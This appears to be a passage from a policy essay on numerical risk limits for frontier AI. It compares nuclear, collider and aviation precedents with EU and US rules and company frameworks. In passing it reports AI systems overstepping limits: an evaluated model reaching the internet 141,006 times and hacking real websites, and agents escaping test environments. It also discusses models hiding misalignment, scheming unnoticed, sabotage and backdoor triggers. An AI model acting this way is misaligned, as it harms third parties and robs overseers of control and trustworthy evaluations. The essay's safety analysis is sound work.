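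The argument about computation is stronger. *The Alignment Trap* proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for every combination of values of its variables. For any formula, Yao constructs a system that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. A quick method for checking every possible system would therefore solve the hard problem quickly too. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but coNP-completeness alone does not imply that the checking would take longer than the age of the universe, as the preprint warns.

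The preprint extends this result to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted failure rate is below the smallest nonzero failure rate the system could have. Suppose a system has *m* yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely. The smallest nonzero failure rate is then one in 2ᵐ. For a target of one in a billion, the result applies only when *m* is 29 or less. Such a system has at most 537 million input combinations, few enough for a computer to test them all. The result therefore stops applying to this target as the system grows, although *The Alignment Trap* claims that one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

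The proof that perfect safety is hard to check remains valid. The preprint focuses on the worst case because a capable AI may search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour gives little assurance. That is a good reason to demand safety for every input, but the theorem concerns a different worst case, the hardest system that anyone could submit for checking. It shows that no quick method works for all systems. It does not settle whether a developer can build a particular system that is easy to check.

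Engineers cannot quickly verify every possible program, but they already write programs in small parts, prove something about each part and combine the results. The controller for the tank was easy to verify because it had one input and one decision to make. A regulator could refuse approval unless the developer supplies a proof, and would not have to solve the general problem of verifying any possible program. *The Alignment Trap* itself lists three ways forward, including limiting an AI's capabilities to keep verification feasible and using designs that are safe by construction.

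By contrast, nobody designed the weights of frontier models to be easy to check. The preprint also describes a model with a hidden trigger that no one could find without breaking strong encryption, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result. If a regulator demanded proof for a finished frontier model, its developer might therefore be unable to provide it. Developers would have to plan for verification from the start, as Russell wants, or use the model only for tasks where a separate program can check each output before anyone acts on it.

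## Whether a very small calculated probability can be believed

Suppose a developer tested its AI, modelled the risks, proved what it could and calculated a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. A regulator would still have to ask how likely it is that the developer made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the calculated figure. They applied this argument to physics experiments, where the theory is much better established than any theory of AI.

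### The chance that the argument is flawed

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated figure, even to zero, would still leave a risk of one in a million.

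Ord and colleagues regard one in 1,000 as an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. People who calculate risks are probably more careful, but they are unlikely to be thousands of times more careful.

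A calculated probability can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A computer-checked proof can rule out arithmetic mistakes, but it would not have caught this omission from the model.

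An unknown flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more, so allowing for flaws raises it. For a larger risk, such as 10 percent, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong too. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that regulators should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the remaining 10 percent would leave the risk at about one in 10 million.

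The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Finding a flaw returns people to whatever they had reason to believe before they heard the argument, so it does not make catastrophe likely. For example, people have no reason to think that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, even though nobody can prove that it won't.

### Trinity and the three-in-a-million figure

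In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and thought such a reaction extremely unlikely. The first nuclear test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

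Teller and two colleagues set out the case for safety in a report the following year. For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, and they calculated that the losses would always be greater. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. Experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than they had assumed, so their error had been on the safe side.

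The often-quoted probability for Trinity has a much weaker basis. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was "slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. A news report on Tegmark's "Compton constant", quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), contains the same error.

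Even Buck's version is doubtful. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe rejected the figure and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

Bethe was right that the atmosphere would not ignite. But a claim that something is "impossible" also rests on an argument, which can be wrong, and Bethe (1946) had earlier called public concern about such a reaction "very well taken". Less than nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory got Castle Bravo's yield wrong by a factor of two to four. The atmospheric calculation deserved more trust than the yield prediction because it had a margin for error. According to Nautilus, it showed no danger even with very generous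 estimates of the bomb's temperature.

### What the collider reviews missed

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people similarly feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues replied in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that four separate conditions would all have to hold for this to happen, and that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

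A second group used the survival of stars to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an early version of the reviewers' paper described the second group's result as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, then described hypothetical ways the cosmic-ray limits could fail, although these did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. In a later version, the reviewers acknowledged that strangelets with certain properties could invalidate all the limits based on observation.

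RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored a bias in the record, since no one would be here to examine it if a catastrophe had happened. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion had been right, but the laboratory had relied on a flawed argument for it.

For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the main fear was black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous one failed:

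1. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous in a collider yet harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and known physics suggests that they could not.
3. If they did lose it, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

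Their paper gave no probability, but Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much higher than the estimate itself. That is clearly correct, and the three arguments are better evidence of safety than the number.

Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Their demand seems too strict, because only speculation gave any reason to expect a disaster.

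### Core melts and calculated frequencies

Reactors provide a more direct test, because enough of them have had accidents to estimate a rate. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors, including three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors had by then run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so the rate was roughly one accident per 1,900 reactor-years. The French company Areva calculated a rate of seven accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its newest design. If every reactor had been that safe, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.01.

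Raju concludes that the record rules out the industry's figures, but none of the eight reactors had one of the new designs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues object that a worldwide average treats very different plants as interchangeable and ignores decades of improvements. The table gives their figures.

| Basis | Core damage per reactor-year |
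|---|---|
| World accident record, counted in different ways | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 |
| US accident record (Three Mile Island only) | 1 in 3,840 |
| Calculations for operating US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Calculations for new designs | 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 |

The American record is compatible with the calculations for American plants, which average about one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, there would be a one-in-six chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. But a record this short is only a weak test of a one-in-20,000 figure, and it cannot test a figure of one in 25 million.

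A calculation that treats failures as independent can badly underestimate the chance that they happen together, as Fukushima showed. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of 12 of the 13 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Modern analysts allow for shared causes of failure, but only the ones they have thought of. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that published uncertainty ranges typically reflect doubts about the inputs but not about the model. Even without doubts about the model, the top of the range is often ten or more times the bottom.

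The NRC once said it did not regard the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimates of overall risk as reliable. It kept using the method partly because a calculation can reveal weak points even when its total is doubtful. The study showed that a small pipe break could be a greater danger than the large break that engineers had designed plants to withstand. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups. Later assessments highlighted fires and the loss of all electrical power, and plant owners made changes as a result. Estimates of how much a change to a plant would reduce the risk are also more reliable than estimates of the total, because many errors affect both the before and after figures.

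### The 737 MAX and Downer's argument

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any unwanted activation, so it did not classify such a failure as catastrophic, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop the design. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. Under the FAA's definition, a catastrophic failure should not occur in the life of a fleet, but this one occurred twice in the first two years of service. The fatal mistake was the assumption about pilots, which a more precise failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected.

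Airliners are nevertheless very safe. John Downer, who studies how societies judge the safety of technology, notes in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that there were 51 fatal airline accidents in 1929, about one per million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that tests and models alone could never have established the reliability of airliners, because even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors. He attributes that reliability to long service and cautious design changes, which let manufacturers learn from failures. He concludes that other industries cannot easily copy these practices, and that people should doubt similar claims of reliability for technologies without such a history.

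Downer's argument weakens the case for treating a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof of safety. It does not show that the calculations were useless. Manufacturers analysed their designs throughout this history, so nobody can tell from the safety record how much the analysis contributed. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so no single model builds up a safety record like an airliner's.

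### What a credible figure for AI would need

Russell's target of one in 100 million per year applies to the risk from a flawed safety argument as well as the calculated risk. The chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the yearly risk if it is, must therefore be below one in 100 million. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of a flaw for three levels of that yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of extinction if the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw |
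|---|---|
| 1 percent (about 10 percent over a decade) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 20,000 (the median superforecaster's estimate, per year) | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

For colliders, the last row or an even lower risk seems reasonable. For AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". They come from rough expert judgement, but the paper argues that decision-makers have nothing better to use. On the superforecasters' estimate, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would have to be at most one in 5,000, a fifth of the one in 1,000 that Ord and colleagues consider optimistic. On the 1 percent estimate, it would have to be one in a million.

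Independent arguments could close much of this gap. If two arguments shared no assumptions and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million. But safety tests and monitoring, for example, could both fail if a model could detect when people were watching. A one-in-10,000 chance of such a shared mistake would make the chance that both arguments are flawed about 100 times higher. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations and that a red team try to show that the danger is real.

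AI has no natural experiment like cosmic rays. The nearest precedent for superintelligence is the rise of human intelligence, which went badly for many other species. Developers can still test their risk models on smaller and more common failures, as Ord and colleagues suggest. If a risk model predicts that agents will try to leave their test environment once in 1,000 runs, the developer can check that figure, but not the model's estimate of what an escaped agent would do next.

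A developer can also reduce the harm from a wrong argument, for instance by restricting what the AI can do and which systems it can reach. That moves the AI down the table, where a less reliable argument is enough. A looser target would also allow a less reliable argument. If the limit were one in 10,000 per year and the risk if the argument were flawed were 1 percent, a one-in-100 chance of a flaw would be acceptable. At the same risk, Russell's target requires the chance of a flaw to be 10,000 times smaller.

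## What laws and company policies require instead

As of December 2026, neither the main AI laws nor the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Levy and Perl compared the rules of the European Union, China and the United States and found that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Lawmakers and companies rely on four substitutes.

A capability threshold specifies the safeguards a model must have once it can do a certain thing. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic protects such models with filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures. The threshold does not set a maximum probability of an attack once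 these safeguards are in place.

A severity threshold specifies an amount of harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify a probability.

A qualitative judgement expresses the risk in words, such as "very low". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar for models that could sabotage the organisations using them. Developers of these models should make "a strong argument" that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Whoever judges the argument decides how small the remaining chance must be.

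### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but may do so in words. The code gives three examples of an adequate estimate: a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

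The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the most serious risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier's definition may include a risk estimate but does not have to. The company must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, tests may understate its abilities, and attackers may get around its safeguards.

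If the risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, close to a safety case, that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

Each company chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must choose in advance, so it cannot relax its standard just before a release. But the company can still set a loose standard at the start, and it can revise the standard later if it records the change and the reason.

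The code does allow companies to use numbers. They must forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and may give the forecast as a probability distribution. The code also lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as a possible safeguard. Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

### American laws and bills

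SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. The law also gives public bodies new powers to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

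The Carnegie review defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, because rules made too early could lock in methods that do not work. That argument is good when harms happen often enough to learn from, but weaker when the harm is extinction. The review calls SB 53 a first step and says California needs better incident reporting and a stronger system for evaluating models. Incident reports could supply some of the data on near misses that risk models now lack.

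Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a similar severity threshold. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it might cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, a requirement that suits an attack in preparation better than a gradual loss of control.

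Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models, and the companies could pay them. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

This reverses the burden of proof in Russell's argument, because a model goes ahead unless the government can show that it is dangerous. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, the model goes ahead, whereas Russell's approach would stop it.

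By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, none of them law, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Russell's proposal, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could later adopt a numerical target, or it could approve models based on a qualitative argument.

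### How large a harm counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines a severity threshold with capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "high" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development. The safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently".

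The documents differ widely in how much harm they cover.

| Document | Harm covered |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic's draft bill | About the same |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's threshold for new biological or chemical weapons | Consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19 |

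A permitted probability suitable for the first row would be far too high for the last, and none of the rows describes extinction.

### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When it introduced these reports in February 2026, it wrote that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026), but it gives its overall conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

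Anthropic's August report, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives a formula for the risk from misalignment but no numbers to put in it. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, hidden misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic judges severe, widespread and hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm.

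Such words can describe very different risks. Suppose safeguards fail half the time, and one such failure in ten leads to extinction. If "very unlikely" means a one-in-100 chance per year, the yearly risk of extinction is one in 2,000. If it means one in 100,000, the risk is one in 2 million. Meeting Russell's target of one in 100 million would require "very unlikely" to mean one in 5 million.

Anthropic's argument supported a "very low" risk rating, but the company settled on "low" because it was uncertain about the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction, though Anthropic made it in words rather than numbers. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't scheme unnoticed. According to the report, if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

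Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of the company's evaluations, an AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on AI that automates research. With access to unpublished material, it concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. The review seriously tested Anthropic's reasoning, but METR had no figure to check because the rating was expressed in words.

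### Do the thresholds fall short of safety engineering?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without following its methods. In established practice, society first decides how much risk to tolerate. Analysts turn that decision into a threshold, and a safety case then shows that a particular system meets it. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to set the threshold. They also criticise company claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the companies neither define the catastrophe nor state a permitted probability.

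For comparison, engineers use safety integrity levels for industrial equipment. A protective system at level 1 may fail on up to one in ten of the times it has to act, compared with one in 10,000 at level 4.

They also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and leave the decision to others. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one in 100 million. The second figure matches Russell's, but Starr meant an individual's chance of dying, not the chance that everyone dies.

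The objection about who decides is fair. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The objection about missing numbers is weaker, because aviation regulators do not set failure rates for software either.

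Khlaaf and Myers West also believe that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's safety without reference to a specific use. They would set a separate threshold for each use, such as selecting military targets. That would be a great improvement for AI in weapons and power stations, but it would not cover a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has given it a use. They regard existential risk as speculative.

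### Can companies measure capabilities?

The usual defence of capability thresholds is that companies can measure what a model can do, but not the probability of catastrophe. A tester can check whether a model finds a flaw in a program without estimating how many criminals would exploit it. For a related reason, Koessler and colleagues argued against using a numerical limit alone to decide whether a model may go ahead.

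The defence works best for narrow abilities, but even then, results depend on how testers ask. Levy and Perl cite a study in which small changes to the form of a request that kept its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 percent of cases.

Broad abilities are harder to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress, or expects it to. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the current version, based on what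 it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Capability thresholds were supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary because they could be measured.

A company can also weaken what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be true, but the strictest safeguards now depend on what competitors do.

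### Turning the substitutes into numbers

The easiest change for a regulator would be to attach numbers to the qualitative ratings. The FAA does this for aircraft, using the phrase "extremely improbable" in a regulation and giving a figure for it in the accompanying guidance. If a regulator defined "very low" as less than one in 100,000 per year, Anthropic's move to "low" would have a definite meaning, and METR could say by what factor its own estimate differed. But aviation figures can be checked against accident records, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The ratings would still be estimates rather than bounds, and probably too rough to compare with Russell's target.

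Severity thresholds already define events precisely enough to set a limit on how often they may happen. For example, extending the Dutch nuclear rule to an accident that kills 50 people gives a permitted chance of one in 2.5 million per year. Risk models of cyberattacks or biological misuse could produce an estimate to compare with such a limit, though it might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Meeting the limit would provide little information about the risk of extinction, which could happen in other ways.

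A regulator could set a capability threshold by choosing a numerical limit on risk, then using a risk model to work out which ability would push the risk above that limit. Testers would still check only the ability, but the threshold would be based on a public decision about risk, as Khlaaf and Myers West want. This could work for some kinds of misuse, but nobody has a credible model that connects a test score to a probability of loss of control.

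Regulators could set firmer limits on events that companies can count. Three hacking incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. If the runs were independent and typical of future ones, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. To be as confident that the rate was below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without an incident.

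Outsiders would also need to trust the count. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice, and the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a regulator enforcing such a limit would have to accept part of the company's record without verifying it.

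## Whether a target nobody can meet amounts to a ban

Critics of numerical targets argue that a limit like Russell's would be a de facto ban on frontier AI, meaning a rule that does not explicitly forbid the technology but that no one can meet in practice. A de facto ban differs from a moratorium, which explicitly forbids something for a fixed time or until some condition holds, and from a licence, which at least some applicants can obtain.

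A rule that nobody can meet today may be only a temporary barrier if somebody later finds a way to meet it, but until then it is hard to tell apart from a permanent ban. A developer might conceivably show one day that its AI meets a limit of one in 100 million per year. But in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that the acceptable risk of human extinction was probably zero. No evidence can establish a probability of zero, so a law with that limit would be a permanent ban.

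### Does the rule forbid the work that could satisfy it?

Critics argue that no existing method can show that a frontier model meets the target, and that researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by building it. On this view, a rule that stops researchers from building AI also stops them from finding the missing method, so nobody ever satisfies the rule.

The first step is correct for the most capable general-purpose agents and a limit near one in 100 million, but it does not apply to all AI. The developer of a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins could easily argue that people will not lose control of it.

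The second step is only partly true. Researchers learned how well they could forecast a model's misbehaviour by studying real conversations, and they learned how test environments fail from agents that escaped them. But those models were far less dangerous than a superintelligence, and work on proofs or assistance games does not require a frontier model. Nobody can learn how a superintelligence would behave without building one, and building it could cause the catastrophe.

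The third step depends on what the rule covers.

| The rule applies to | What developers may still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Train and study any model privately | A model could escape or cause harm before release |
| Training above a set size | Study existing and smaller models | The findings may not hold for more capable models |
| Research towards more capable AI | Use existing AI and study its safety | Researchers lose many ways of finding new evidence |

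The argument that a target nobody can meet amounts to a ban is largely right if the target covers research, but wrong if it covers only release. In that case developers could still build and test systems that don't yet meet the target, just as aircraft manufacturers fly prototypes before certification and drug companies give unapproved medicines to volunteers in trials.

A rule on training falls in between. A regulator could let developers train slightly larger models one at a time, and use evidence from each to decide whether to allow the next. That would keep evidence coming in, but it works only if dangerous abilities appear gradually, and every step carries some risk.

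### The October 2025 statement

Some campaigners openly ask for a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement, quoted in full in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

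Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed the proposal, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called the proposal a moratorium.

The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause that the institute had requested in 2023. Russell told Handelsblatt that he was not demanding a ban, only saying that nobody should build AGI until it is clear how to make it safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, reads the statement narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing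 superintelligence about. On that reading, people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect the rule to have little effect for many years.

Besides its openness, the statement differs from a numerical target in that it covers development rather than release and contains no figure. A company could prove that its system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and still not be allowed to build it because the public did not want it. Scientists might also reach a consensus without anyone calculating a probability.

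Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He objected most to the conditions for lifting the prohibition. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for superintelligence never to be built. He worried about a rule that applies "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were added to win over people like Ball.

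### Can anyone prove a negative?

Tegmark and Ball debated the statement in November 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates, whose host, Shapira, published a transcript titled *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball first argued that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any definition would also cover useful systems. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than any person at legal reasoning and programming. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He thought that in practice the government would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

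Events since then give Ball some support. By late 2026, AI systems were proving important mathematical results, and no catastrophe had followed. But in the same year, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment.

Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. It would list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause these harms. If it couldn't, the regulator would tell it to come back when it could. He took the idea from the rules for medicines, whose makers have to measure both side effects and benefits. In his view, the rule only shifts the burden of proof to the company.

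Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. He said the FAA asks a manufacturer for positive statements about parts of the aircraft, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, and about how the manufacturer manages risk, not for proof that the aircraft won't crash. Tegmark accepted this description but said the government ultimately wants a figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and leaves the company to decide how to achieve it.

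Tegmark and Ball were both partly right about aviation. The FAA's rule on catastrophic failure conditions does require a claim about what the aircraft will not do, though not proof that it will never crash. A limit of one in 100 million would not require such proof either, so Ball's objection works against a target of zero but not against other targets. But he was right that engineers build up the figure from facts about parts, and that much of certification concerns how a company works. Tegmark wrongly told Ball that the NRC's benchmark for core damage was a legal requirement.

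Ball then asked what the positive statements would be for a system as general as a frontier model. Tegmark could name harms that a company should rule out, but not the properties of a model that would rule them out. Ball's question is a better objection than the one about proving a negative, and it is close to what the evidence on testing and proof suggests.

### Should standards wait for experience?

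Ball said that regulation of technology in the United States usually starts with companies releasing a product, some people suffering harm, and courts awarding damages. Engineers gradually agree on standards, and governments eventually adopt them. He thought standards written without this experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He expected the process to take a decade or more for AI. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball said it might.

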